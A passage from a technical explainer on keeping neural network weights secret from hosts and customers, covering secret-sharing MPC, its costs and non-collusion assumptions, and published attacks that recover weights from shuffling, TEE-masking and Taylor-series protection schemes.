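3. Each host takes its share of *c*, adds −2 times its share of *b* and −3 times its share of *a*. The first host also adds (−2) × (−3) = 6. After wrapping around, the hosts have 69 and 44, which are shares of 113, or 12.

The method works because the weight is *a* − 2 and the input is *b* − 3. Their product is therefore *ab* − 2*b* − 3*a* + 6, or 35 − 14 − 15 + 6 = 12.

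Both hosts see the −2 and the −3, but these reveal nothing as long as *a* and *b* are random and unknown. The hosts must use each triple only once. If they used the same *a* for the weights 3 and 8, they would see −2 and 3 and know that the weights differ by 5.

In CrypTen, a trusted third party supplies the triples, and it must not collude with either host. A supplier that knows *a* is 5 can work out that the weight is 3 if a host tells it the −2. The model's owner could supply the triples without putting the weights at risk, since it already knows them, but it would have to deliver new triples for every prediction. The hosts can also produce triples themselves with other cryptographic methods, but this takes longer.

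### The cost of a comparison

Many neural networks apply a function called ReLU between layers, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. This is trivial on an ordinary processor, but under MPC it usually takes far more work than a multiplication, because neither host can see whether a shared number is negative.

In arithmetic that wraps around at 101, the numbers from 51 to 100 can stand for −50 to −1. If one host has the share 57 and the other has 47, the sum wraps around to 3, which is positive. If the other share is 30 instead, the sum is 87, which stands for −14. The sign depends on both shares and on whether their sum wraps around. To find the sign without showing each other their shares, the hosts have to work on individual bits, and each bit can affect the next through a carry.

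*CrypTFlow2* (Rathee, Rathee and colleagues, 2020) does this with much less traffic by comparing blocks of bits and then combining the results in pairs. One ReLU on a 32-bit number takes 3,298 bits of traffic and 7 rounds of messages, compared with 32,256 bits and 2 rounds for an older method. Multiplying two such numbers with a ready-made triple takes 128 bits and one round.

Large layers make the difference more obvious. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning*, measured both operations with 21 servers. A matrix multiplication with about 16.8 million products required 1.1 megabytes of traffic per server, while ReLU on 4,096 numbers required 5.3 megabytes.

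Still, MPC can compare values, which most encryption schemes for neural networks cannot do directly. This lets designers approximate a smooth function in pieces. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) does this for GeLU, a function used in many language models. GeLU is nearly zero below −4 and nearly equal to its input above 3, so *PUMA* needs polynomials only between those points, and unusually large values cause no trouble. On three language tasks, the protected models' scores stayed within 0.011 of the originals.

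The hosts can also find the highest score and send the customer only shares of the winning label, so nobody needs to see the scores and the owner doesn't need to take part.

### Two-party protocols

Many well-known MPC systems are designed for two parties, one of which holds the model. *Gazelle* (Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan, 2018) gives the example of a hospital that has trained a network to detect eye disease and wants to sell predictions. The hospital's machine has the network, the user's machine has a retinal image, and the protocol gives the user the diagnosis. The hospital learns nothing about the image, and the user learns the number and size of the layers but not the weights.

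*Delphi* (Mishra, Lehmkuhl and colleagues, 2020) and work by Rathee and colleagues address the same problem. Their protocols protect the weights from the customer, but the service provider's machine has them in readable form. The same is true of many newer systems. *SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states that current two-party protocols let the server compute with its "plaintext model weight".

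An owner who ran the provider's half of the protocol on a rented machine would expose the weights to the host, as in ordinary cloud hosting. An owner who ran that half on its own premises would have more work than if it ran the classifier there normally, because taking part in the protocol takes much longer.

Giving one share of the weights to the host and the other to the customer doesn't work either, because the host could open a customer account and collect both shares.

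### Outsourced protocols

An owner who wants to hand over the work needs a protocol in which outsiders do all the computing, as in PUMA. The owner splits the weights among three servers, the customer splits the input among the same three, and the servers return shares of the answer. The owner can then go offline.

PUMA uses replicated secret sharing, in which each server holds two of three shares. The weight 3 might become the shares 20, 35 and 49, which add up to 104. The first server gets 20 and 35, the second 35 and 49, and the third 49 and 20. Each server lacks one random share, so its two shares reveal nothing about the weight, but any two servers together have all three.

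The overlap makes triples unnecessary. Suppose the customer splits the input 4 into 10, 50 and 45 and distributes them in the same way. For every pair of a weight share and an input share, at least one server has both numbers. The servers divide these pairs among themselves, multiply each pair and add up their products, getting 35, 18 and 60. These results sum to 113, which is 12 modulo 101. Each server then masks its result with fresh randomness and sends it to a neighbour, so that every server again has two shares.

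*FALCON* (Wagh, Tople and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kind of sharing for a service that also trains the model. The finished weights exist only as shares, so no server ever has a readable copy. On average, FALCON made predictions about eight times faster than SecureNN, an earlier three-server system.

Shares take up more space than ordinary weights. PUMA uses 64-bit numbers, and each server stores two per weight, which takes 16 bytes. For LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, that is about 112 gigabytes per server. ResNet-20 needs about 4 megabytes.

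### Whether the hosts will keep their shares apart

All of this depends on non-collusion, the assumption that the hosts do not pool what they hold. If the two hosts in the first example share their numbers, they can add 57 and 47 to recover the weight. They don't have to break any encryption or tamper with the service, and the owner would probably never notice.

The assumption fails if one provider rents out both machines, because it can read the memory of both. Dong and colleagues ran PUMA on three Alibaba Cloud servers, and Zhang and colleagues also used Alibaba's machines. This is reasonable for measuring speed, but a company that copied the setup would have no protection from Alibaba. Using two providers may not be enough either, since one may rent its machines from the other.

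A person or a court can obtain both shares even when the hosts are otherwise independent. Both hosts might hire the same maintenance firm, whose administrator can log in to both machines. The owner's engineer might have the passwords for both accounts. A court could order each host to hand over its share, which would give the authorities the whole model even though neither host had cheated. Using hosts in different countries makes such orders harder to obtain, unless the countries cooperate.

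Researchers disagree about how far to rely on the assumption that the parties won't collude. Wagh and colleagues rely on "government regulations or other social deterrents" to enforce it. Their example is a joint service by Facebook, Google and Microsoft for detecting images of child abuse, where strict laws would punish collusion. Rathee and colleagues call a non-colluding third party an "untenable assumption". Their protocol doesn't need one, because each of the two parties is protecting its own secret and has no reason to give it away.

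A company that rents machines is still clearly safer with two independent hosts than with one. A dishonest administrator at either host finds only random numbers, and so does a technician who probes the memory chips, an attack that can defeat a trusted execution environment. An intruder has to break into both hosts to recover the weights. The remaining danger is that the hosts collude, and they have more to gain from this when the model is more valuable.

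An attacker could also combine an old backup of one share with a copy of the other stolen years later, perhaps after one host has bought the other. The owner can guard against this by refreshing the shares, for example by adding 10 to the first and subtracting 10 from the second. The new shares, 67 and 37, still add up to 3 after wrapping around, but the old 57 and the new 37 add up to 94. Refreshing only helps if it happens between the thefts at the two hosts.

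Adding hosts raises the number that must collude to recover the weights. CrypTen keeps the weights secret as long as at least one party does not collude, but more parties slow the computation. *Federated Inference* (2026) tested small classifiers with CrypTen and found that going from two parties to five raised the time per prediction from under a second to several seconds, even without network delays. Zhang and colleagues used up to 63 servers, but the number of servers can overstate the protection. In one of their settings with 21 servers, the guarantee holds only if at most three collude.

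The owner could also put each share in a trusted execution environment, ideally with chips from different makers. The hosts would then have to break both environments as well as collude. *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware*, by Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues, also combines the two techniques, but to make the cryptography more efficient. Its system runs on two non-colluding cloud providers and uses trusted hardware only in a limited role.

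### A host that breaks the rules

Security depends on whether each host follows the protocol, as well as on whether the hosts collude. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025), a survey of MPC and encryption for language models, finds that most research assumes honest-but-curious parties, which follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the data they see. Such a host is less of a threat here than in ordinary hosting, because its memory holds only shares of the weights.

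A malicious host can do more, especially if it is also a customer. Suppose the last layer computes the score 2*h*₁ − 3*h*₂ from two hidden values. The host submits the same input twice, adding 1 to its share of *h*₁ the second time. The other host can't see the change, and the score rises by 2, which is the first weight. Repeating this for each hidden value reveals the whole layer. Returning only labels would slow the attack but not stop it.

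Fang, Zheng and Gu (2026) warn that malicious customers can also make two-party protocols leak the model's parameters if those protocols were designed for honest-but-curious parties.

Maliciously secure protocols add checks that catch such changes. In FALCON, two of the three servers hold a copy of each share, so two servers can detect a change made by the third. The computation either finishes correctly or stops. A server can still refuse to take part, which interrupts the service but doesn't expose the weights. The checks don't prevent collusion, since two servers can follow the protocol and pool their shares afterwards.

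The checks add time and network traffic. According to *SMASH*, a recent framework for language models, earlier maliciously secure systems suffer a "performance collapse" on large models, mainly because of the traffic needed for nonlinear functions. SMASH is meant to fix this, as is the three-server system for models such as BERT and GPT in *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025).

### Time and traffic per prediction

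Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, report some of the fastest results so far. They use function secret sharing, in which each server receives a key for its part of a function, such as a comparison, and can evaluate that part without exchanging messages. Their system and the others in this table all assume honest-but-curious servers:

| System | Task | Servers | Network delay | Time | Traffic |
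|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues (2026) | BERT-Base, 128 tokens | 2, with GPUs | None added | 1.15 s | 0.89 GB |
| The same, projected | The same | 2, with GPUs | 0.5 ms | 3.4 s | 0.89 GB |
| The same, projected | The same | 2, with GPUs | 4 ms | 9.9 s | 0.89 GB |
| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | LeNet, one handwritten digit | 11 | 0.2 ms | 1.75 s | 93 MB per server |
| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | VGG16, one small photograph | 11 | 0.2 ms | 37.5 s | 1.7 GB per server |
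| Dong and colleagues (2023) | BERT-Base, 128 tokens | 3 | 1 ms | 33.9 s | 10.8 GB |
| Dong and colleagues (2023) | LLaMA-7B, one token after an 8-token prompt | 3 | 0.1 ms | 200 s | 1.8 GB |

Zhang and colleagues' times include preparation that the servers can do before the input arrives. For VGG16, an image classifier with 16 layers, this preparation takes 29 of the 37.5 seconds.

The times for FuseFSS exclude a similar preparation phase, which takes about a second for BERT-Base and produces 13.7 gigabytes of keys. The servers can use these keys for only one prediction, so an owner who generated them on its own premises would have to send that much data to the hosts for every sentence the model classifies.

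FuseFSS also treats the weights as public unless stated otherwise, because its main purpose is to protect customers' inputs. Ma and colleagues say it also works with secret-shared weights, but this requires extra communication in the linear layers, so hiding the weights would probably take longer. The systems of Dong and Zhang and their colleagues secret-share both the weights and the input.

The network delays in the table create a trade-off between speed and protection against collusion, because the hosts least likely to collude are often far apart. If a neural network has 20 ReLU layers and each takes 7 rounds, the hosts exchange messages 140 times. The total delay is 28 milliseconds within one data centre, at 0.2 milliseconds per round, and 5.6 seconds between distant cities, at 40 milliseconds per round. A faster processor can't reduce this delay.

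Traffic may be the bigger expense. If a company used FuseFSS to sort 100,000 insurance claims a day, its hosts would exchange 89 terabytes daily. At five cents per gigabyte, that would cost about $4,450 a day, not including the machines.

MPC is already practical for a very small classifier, though. The bank's fraud detector needs three multiplications and one comparison. If the hosts have triples ready and use Rathee and colleagues' comparison method, this takes about 8 rounds and less than half a kilobyte of traffic. At 4 milliseconds per round, the bank would have its answer in about 32 milliseconds, fast enough to approve a card payment.

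Shen and colleagues write that existing multiparty computation systems fall short of practical model sizes by up to a hundredfold. The heavy computation has led some researchers to try less demanding methods of concealment, such as the secret permutations in *STIP*.

### Combining MPC with differential privacy in training

Like other cryptographic methods, MPC does not limit what the result reveals. Dong and colleagues note that PUMA cannot stop attacks based on the model's answers, and they suggest using differential privacy against them. Combining MPC with differential privacy is particularly useful when several organisations train a model together.

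If 100 hospitals want to train a classifier on all their patients' records without showing the records to each other, MPC can keep the records secret during training. But the finished model may have memorised some of them, so the hospitals also need to add noise. Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 22 systems that combine cryptography and differential privacy in this way. They call the protection during training "input confidentiality" and the protection the noise adds "output privacy".

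A central difficulty is deciding who draws the noise. If one hospital drew all of it, that hospital could subtract it and see the exact result. If each hospital added enough noise to protect its own records without help, as in the local model of differential privacy, the total noise would be much larger than necessary. Capano and colleagues mention a Google system using the local model that failed to detect a signal shared by a million users, despite billions of reports.

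Most of the reviewed systems have each participant add a small part of the noise. If each of 100 hospitals adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the sum has a standard deviation of 10. One hospital's noise would be too little to protect its data, but cryptography ensures that others see only the sum. If 50 hospitals collude and subtract their own noise, the remaining noise has a standard deviation of about 7. The hospitals therefore have to decide in advance how many colluders to allow for and add enough extra noise to make up for them.

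The servers can instead use MPC to draw the noise jointly, so that none of them knows it or can subtract it, but this is slower. Capano and colleagues found no system that does this for the noise DP-SGD adds to gradients when training deep networks, and they suspect the overhead is the reason.

In federated learning, the hospitals train on their own premises and use cryptography only to add up their updates. For example, two hospitals agree on a secret number, 30. One adds it to its update of 5 and sends 35, while the other subtracts it from its update of 8 and sends −22. The server adds these and gets the correct total, 13, without seeing either update. Google combines masking and noise in a similar way to train the word predictions in its Gboard keyboard. The server still sees the combined updates, and the participants receive the model, so the weights aren't secret from them.

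In outsourced learning, the hospitals send shares of their records to several servers, which do all the training under MPC. Capano and colleagues found that this can be a thousand times slower than ordinary training, and about ten times slower than the federated approach. But the servers can keep the finished weights split into shares and answer customers' queries with them, as in FALCON. The splitting hides the weights from each server, and the noise added during training limits what customers can learn about any one patient from the answers.

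## Schemes that replace encryption with noise or shuffling

The cryptographic methods hide weights well, but they are slow. According to *STIP*, a paper on protecting models that run on rented machines, one encrypted system needs 25 minutes and 90 gigabytes of traffic to produce a single token with the small language model GPT-2. Some designers therefore leave part of the computation unencrypted and disguise the exposed numbers with a faster method, such as adding noise or putting them in a secret order. Reordering takes almost no time because the computer only moves numbers around.

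### SAFHIRE

Biswas, Chartier and colleagues (2025), in *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, propose a system of this kind called SAFHIRE. They measured how an existing homomorphic encryption system spends its time and found that bootstrapping, the step that refreshes a worn-out ciphertext, took between 63% and 82% of it. SAFHIRE avoids bootstrapping by having the customer decrypt the results after every layer:

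1. The customer encrypts the layer's input and sends it to the server.
2. The server applies its weights and offsets to the encrypted input.
3. The server puts the encrypted results in a secret random order and returns them.
4. The customer decrypts them, applies the nonlinear function and encrypts the new values for the next layer.
5. The server restores the original order and continues.

The fourth step works with the numbers in any order because functions such as ReLU are applied to each number separately. In one test, SAFHIRE classified a small photograph with ResNet-20 in 114 seconds, while the existing system took 866.5 seconds on the same hardware.

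In SAFHIRE, the adversary is the customer. The server holds every weight in readable form, so the system could not protect a company's weights from its host even if the shuffling worked perfectly. It is relevant here because Biswas and colleagues cite differential privacy as one reason the weights stay secret from the customer.

Without the shuffling, a customer could recover a layer with *d* inputs by sending *d* + 1 queries, as with the one-layer classifier. The shuffling leaves the returned numbers correct but puts them in an unknown order. A layer with 512 outputs has 512! possible orders, a number with 1,167 digits.

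### Shuffle-model differential privacy

In the shuffle model of differential privacy, each person adds noise to their own record, as in the local model. A trusted shuffler then mixes the reports so that nobody can tell who sent which one. The mixing strengthens the privacy guarantee. If 10,000 people each use a local method with an ε of 1, the formula that Biswas and colleagues use gives the shuffled collection an ε of about 0.21, with a δ of one in a million.

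They apply this result to a layer's outputs. The small errors left by the encryption replace the people's noise, and the secret order replaces the shuffler. Under their theorem, if each output already satisfies local differential privacy with some ε₀ and δ₀, the shuffled layer satisfies a stronger guarantee, whose δ includes a term that grows with *n*δ₀, where *n* is the number of outputs.

### Why rounding removes the noise

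Kim and Lee refuted this argument in a paper for the 2026 ESORICS security conference. SAFHIRE's values lie on a grid, for example at multiples of 1/256, and decryption rounds each number to the nearest grid point. This gives the right answer only if the error is less than half a step, here 1/512. The customer can therefore remove all the noise by rounding, and has to do so for the service to work.

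Suppose a layer has two inputs and three outputs. Its weights are (3, 1), (−2, 4) and (5, 0), its offsets are 1, 2 and 0, and the grid consists of whole numbers.

| Input sent | Exact results | Shuffled results with noise | After rounding and sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1, 2, 0 | 2.3, −0.2, 1.1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| (1, 0) | 4, 0, 5 | 5.2, 3.7, 0.4 | 0, 4, 5 |
| (0, 1) | 2, 6, 0 | −0.3, 2.1, 6.4 | 0, 2, 6 |

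With *d* + 1 queries, the customer learns the sorted offsets and, for each column of weights, the sorted sums of weights and offsets. Choosing a new output order for every query does not prevent this, because reordering the outputs does not change the sorted list.

In later layers, the server also rearranges the customer's input when it undoes the previous shuffle. Biswas and colleagues conclude that the customer then sees only unordered mixtures of columns, but Kim and Lee show that an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere still picks out exactly one column, although the customer does not know which. If the rearrangement stays fixed, *d* such inputs cover every column once. If the server draws a new one for each request, some columns repeat and the customer needs more queries. For a layer with 576 inputs, about 5,400 queries are enough to find every column with at least 95% probability.

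### Two inputs or two models

Even a valid guarantee of this kind would not have kept the weights secret, because differential privacy for inputs only makes it hard to tell which of two inputs a model processed. Keeping the weights secret requires making it hard to tell two models apart when they process the same input.

Suppose the server in the example might instead have a model in which the 5 is a 6. For the input (1, 0), that model returns 0, 4 and 6 after sorting, instead of 0, 4 and 5, so the customer can tell from one query which model the server has. In the guessing game for model secrecy, this customer has an advantage of 1 for any two models whose sorted columns differ.

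The guarantee for inputs does not hold either. The first output in the example is 1 for the input (0, 0) and 4 for the input (1, 0). With errors below 0.5, a result between 3.5 and 4.5 is certain for (1, 0) and impossible for (0, 0). As with the host's view of weights in memory, δ₀ must therefore be at least 1, which allows complete disclosure. Shuffling cannot fix this, because the theorem multiplies δ₀ by the number of results.

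### The attack on ResNet-20

Kim and Lee tested their attack on a ResNet-20 with 21 convolutional layers, using real encryption software. They recovered the sorted columns of all 21 layers without errors in 5,712 queries. They also simulated the attack on eight larger image classifiers with 600 convolutional layers in total, again without errors.

The server could add more noise than rounding can remove. To test this, Kim and Lee trained 20 versions of ResNet-20 from different random starting points, added noise at every layer, and checked whether an attacker could still identify which version was running.

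| Noise relative to half a rounding step | Versions identified | Accuracy of the service |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 20 of 20 | 82.2% |
| 1,000 times | 1 of 20 | 59.0% |
| 5,000 times | 1 of 20 | 10.1% |

With noise at 100 times the limit, the service was as accurate as without extra noise, and the attacker still identified every version. At 1,000 times, the attacker did no better than guessing, but accuracy had fallen from 82.2% to 59.0%. No tested noise level both defeated the attack and kept the service usable. An attacker can also reduce the effect of the noise by averaging repeated answers. At 1,000 times the limit, sending each query five times reduced the average error in the recovered values from 0.92 to 0.38.

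The test measures identification, which is easier than copying. At 100 times the limit, the noise did blur the exact values, with an average error of about 0.11 per column.

### What the attack leaves hidden

The sorted lists show which values a column contains, but not which output each value belongs to. A customer with only these lists cannot rebuild the weight table or run the model.

The lists are still useful for tracing where a model came from. Kim and Lee made 15 retrained versions of five base models and matched all 15 to the right base. A competitor could use this to find out which public model a company started from.

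The lists may also help a thief train a substitute, but the evidence is weaker. After 5,000 ordinary queries, adding information about the size of each column raised a substitute's accuracy from 71.6% to 74.7%. Column sizes from an unrelated model raised it to 74.0% instead, so most of the gain did not depend on information from the target.

Biswas and colleagues themselves describe a stronger attack on the first layer, where the server does not rearrange the input. In the example, the customer also sends (2, 0) and gets back 7, −2 and 10 in some order. The midpoint of the offset 1 and the result 7 is 4, which appears in the results for (1, 0), so the output with offset 1 has weight 3. By repeating this, the customer can work out which weights belong together, though not the order of the outputs. If several matches fit, a further query such as (3, 0) can show which is correct.

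A thief who obtains the weights in shuffled order does not need the original order, because a network with reordered units still works if the next layer is reordered to match. Biswas and colleagues nonetheless consider exposing the shuffled weights harmless, because guessing the order of 512 outputs is practically impossible and they know of no attack that works with weights in an unknown order.

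### The defence of SAFHIRE

In the journal version of the SAFHIRE paper, the privacy theorem depends on the layer's results already satisfying local differential privacy. Biswas and colleagues say they have only empirical support for this condition. They add that a proof about the weights would have to define neighbouring models and account for repeated queries.

The paper also describes two ways of running the system. If predictions must be exact, only the shuffling keeps the model secret. If the owner wants a formal guarantee, the server has to add noise that is sometimes too large for rounding to remove, which makes predictions less accurate. The paper leaves measuring the loss of accuracy to future work.

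Kim and Lee suggest other ways to stop a customer from using these queries. The server could keep all intermediate results encrypted until the end, or several non-colluding servers could divide the computation. Both bring back much of the overhead that SAFHIRE was designed to avoid.

### Putting shuffled results back in line

Li, Wang and colleagues (ACL, 2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, recover working weights from language models protected by shuffling. The adversary is again the customer, who receives each layer's intermediate results in a new random order for every query.

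The customer sends the same prompt many times. Each run returns almost the same intermediate results in a different order, with small differences because the cryptographic software rounds numbers slightly at random. One run might return 0.31, 2.70 and −1.15, and the next −1.16, 0.32 and 2.69. The customer matches each number with its nearest counterpart, which puts both runs in the same order. At the software's usual precision, this method correctly matched 2,046 of 2,048 values in one of the tested layers.

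The tiny differences between runs also give the customer new equations. After enough runs, the customer can solve for each layer's weights from that layer's matched inputs and outputs. The recovered weights have their rows and columns reordered, but the order is consistent between neighbouring layers, so the model still works.

Li and colleagues tested the attack on GPT-2 and Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million weights. They measured quality by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

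| Model | Original | Stolen copy | Copy after brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 31.8 | 44.5 | 32.4 |
| GPT-2 | 21.1 | 47.9 | 21.2 |

The retraining took at most six minutes. The attack used about 33,000 queries for Pythia-70m and about 49,000 for GPT-2. Li and colleagues estimate that these queries would cost under a dollar at commercial prices. A service that computes under encryption would probably charge more. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the stolen weights are less accurate for larger models, so the results do not show that the attack would work on a model with billions of weights.

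Researchers disagree about which systems this attack threatens. Li and colleagues list Centaur, a 2025 system that combines shuffling with cryptography, among the designs that show customers shuffled intermediate results. Kim and Lee write that Centaur reveals only the final output. They disagree in the same way about STIP. STIP's own description supports Kim and Lee, because it shows customers only the start and end of the computation.

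### STIP and the untrusted host

STIP is designed for a company that runs its model on rented machines. Its designers ran a campus chatbot and an assistant for cars, and needed outside cloud providers because their own computers could not serve all the users. They treat the model's developer, the cloud provider and the user as separate parties. They assume that the provider is honest-but-curious and does not collude with the developer.

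In a shuffling scheme, the developer reorders the weights before uploading them. The bank could upload its fraud detector's weights as (0.5, 2.0, −1.5) instead of (2.0, −1.5, 0.5). If customers rearrange their payment features in the same way, the score is still 0.7. The host has the right three numbers but does not know which feature each one belongs to.

STIP reorders the rows and columns of every weight table in a language model so that each layer's output is in the order the next layer needs. Customers receive the orders for the first and last layers, and the developer keeps the others. LLaMA2-7B works with lists of 4,096 numbers, so each order is one of 4,096! possibilities. The reordered model gives the same predictions as the original, apart from tiny rounding errors, and runs almost as fast.

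A dishonest host can also get this speed and accuracy. If it signs up as a customer, it receives the first and last orders and can then run the whole model without paying the developer. *STIP* calls this risk "model functionality leakage". Reordering hides the original arrangement of the weights, but the host still has a working copy of the model.

The evidence that the values stay private is also weak. STIP's designers report an average distance correlation of 0.062 between the original and reordered weights of a version of GPT-2, where a value near zero means the two appear unrelated. But reordering can produce a low correlation while leaving every value unchanged. If a company has adapted a public model, the host can sort the columns and compare them with those of public models, as Kim and Lee did.

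To stop the host from running the model as a customer, the designers add a trusted execution environment that performs a few small operations. The environment keeps the first and last orderings secret and multiplies the numbers for each token by a random factor that changes with every query. In a test, an attacker easily learned the transformation when it involved only reordering. The attacker made slow progress when a fixed factor was added, and no progress when the factor changed with every query.

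That test may overstate the protection. Multiplying all of a token's numbers by one factor leaves their proportions unchanged, so an attacker could cancel the size of the factor by first scaling every token's list to the same vector length. The attacker would still need the original numbers, which the trusted execution environment hides, but the host may be able to estimate them if the developer started from a public model.

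The designers also ran STIP for three months on a commercial cloud with a language model of 70 billion weights. It processed more than 100 million tokens with 12% more delay than the unprotected service, and nobody reported a privacy incident. The trial is good evidence that the system is fast and reliable, but it provides little evidence about theft, because a host can copy weights from its own memory without anyone noticing.

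### Partly shielded models

Other designs also keep part of the work in a trusted execution environment and send the large multiplications to an ordinary GPU that the host can read. Most date from when such environments had little memory and did not extend to GPUs. On a GPU with a confidential mode, the owner can shield the whole model with little loss of speed.

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) studies how these designs disguise the data they send out. The adversary in the paper owns the device and controls everything outside the trusted execution environment, so it has the same access as an untrusted host.

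TransLinkGuard keeps the weights on the GPU in a secret order. The trusted environment has to put each layer's data in the matching order without revealing that order. To do this, it adds a random list of numbers, called a mask, to the data and reorders the sum. The GPU multiplies the result by the weights. The trusted environment then subtracts the product of the mask and the weights to remove the mask's effect.

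Calculating the mask's effect takes as many multiplications as the GPU did. For one layer of LLaMA-3-8B, Saini and colleagues measured about 70 milliseconds inside the trusted environment, or more than two seconds per token for the whole model. A shortcut is to prepare ten masks and their effects in advance and combine them in random proportions for every query, which takes 0.23 milliseconds per layer.

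### Recovering the order from reused masks

The shortcut makes the masks predictable. Suppose there is only one prepared mask, (1, 2, 3), which the trusted environment multiplies by a random number each time. The secret order moves the first number to second place, the second to third and the third to first.

1. The host submits (0, 0, 0) and sees (6, 2, 4). This is pure mask, so the reordered mask must be a multiple of (3, 1, 2).
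2. The host submits (1, 0, 0) and sees (9, 4, 6).
3. It subtracts 3 × (3, 1, 2), which leaves (0, 1, 0). The first number has therefore moved to second place.

The host finds the other positions the same way. With ten masks, it needs at least ten queries of zeros to learn every combination they can form, and then one query for each position. One layer of LLaMA-3-8B took 14,346 queries and about six minutes, so all 32 layers would take a little over three hours at that rate. The recovered model was exactly as accurate as the original and ran at full speed without the trusted environment.

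Saini and colleagues tried two simple countermeasures, but neither stopped the attack. Preparing more masks made it take proportionally longer, and combining a random selection of masks forced the host to collect more samples. They also showed that the same weakness lets a host recognise the hidden test questions that some systems use to check its work, so a malicious host can answer those correctly and falsify the rest.

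The attack exploits the shortcut, so it does not work against masks that the trusted environment generates anew each time. But in a typical test, fresh masks increased the time to produce the first token from 3.6 seconds to 187 seconds, 52 times as long. Saini and colleagues argue that this delay leaves designers of large models little choice but to reuse masks.

Even with fresh masks, only their secret order would protect the weights on the GPU. Saini and colleagues describe earlier attacks that compare such disguised weights with a known public model to work out the missing parts. Kim and Lee report that ArrowMatch, a 2025 study, also found that disguising the weights around a trusted execution environment is not enough against an adversary who adapts to the defence.

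### TaylorMLP

TaylorMLP is for developers who want to publish a model without revealing its original weights. It replaces some of the weights with coefficients of a Taylor series, a sum of simple terms that approximates a more complicated function. Users can run the published version, but it is up to eight times slower than the original. The slowdown is supposed to discourage abuse and leave a market for the original.

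The adversary is a user who has the published file. A host would be in the same position if an owner uploaded such a file to it. Yang and colleagues found a way to extract the original weights from the published version, which also removes the slowdown. They note that the scheme's claims rested on informal arguments and experiments, with no proof that breaking it would require solving a known hard problem.

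A separate security test has been proposed for schemes of this type, in which an adversary tries to get the same answers with less computation than the published version needs. The adversary might succeed without recovering the exact weights, for example by storing the published numbers less precisely. A scheme that sells speed must also prevent this.

### When a mask does hide the weights

A mask can hide weights perfectly if the owner draws it at random from the whole range of possible values and adds it directly to the weights, using arithmetic that wraps around. The strongest form of the bank's removable noise worked this way. The encryption errors in SAFHIRE do not cover the whole range because they are smaller than half a rounding step.

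The host must also be unable to learn the mask. STIP's basic version gives part of its secret to every customer, so the host can get that part by opening an account. A trusted execution environment can keep the secret from customers, but only as long as its hardware resists attack.

The owner must use each mask only once, like the triples in multiparty computation, because reuse reveals the differences between the hidden numbers. The owner must also replace the masks on data passing between layers for every token, because the host sees new masked data each time.

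The owner could prepare those masks and their effects in advance and use each only once. For the multiplication that Saini and colleagues studied in LLaMA-3-8B, one mask and its effect occupy about 74 kilobytes per layer, or 2.4 megabytes per token across all 32 layers. A million tokens would need about 2.4 terabytes. Someone the owner trusts would also have to calculate the effect of every mask.
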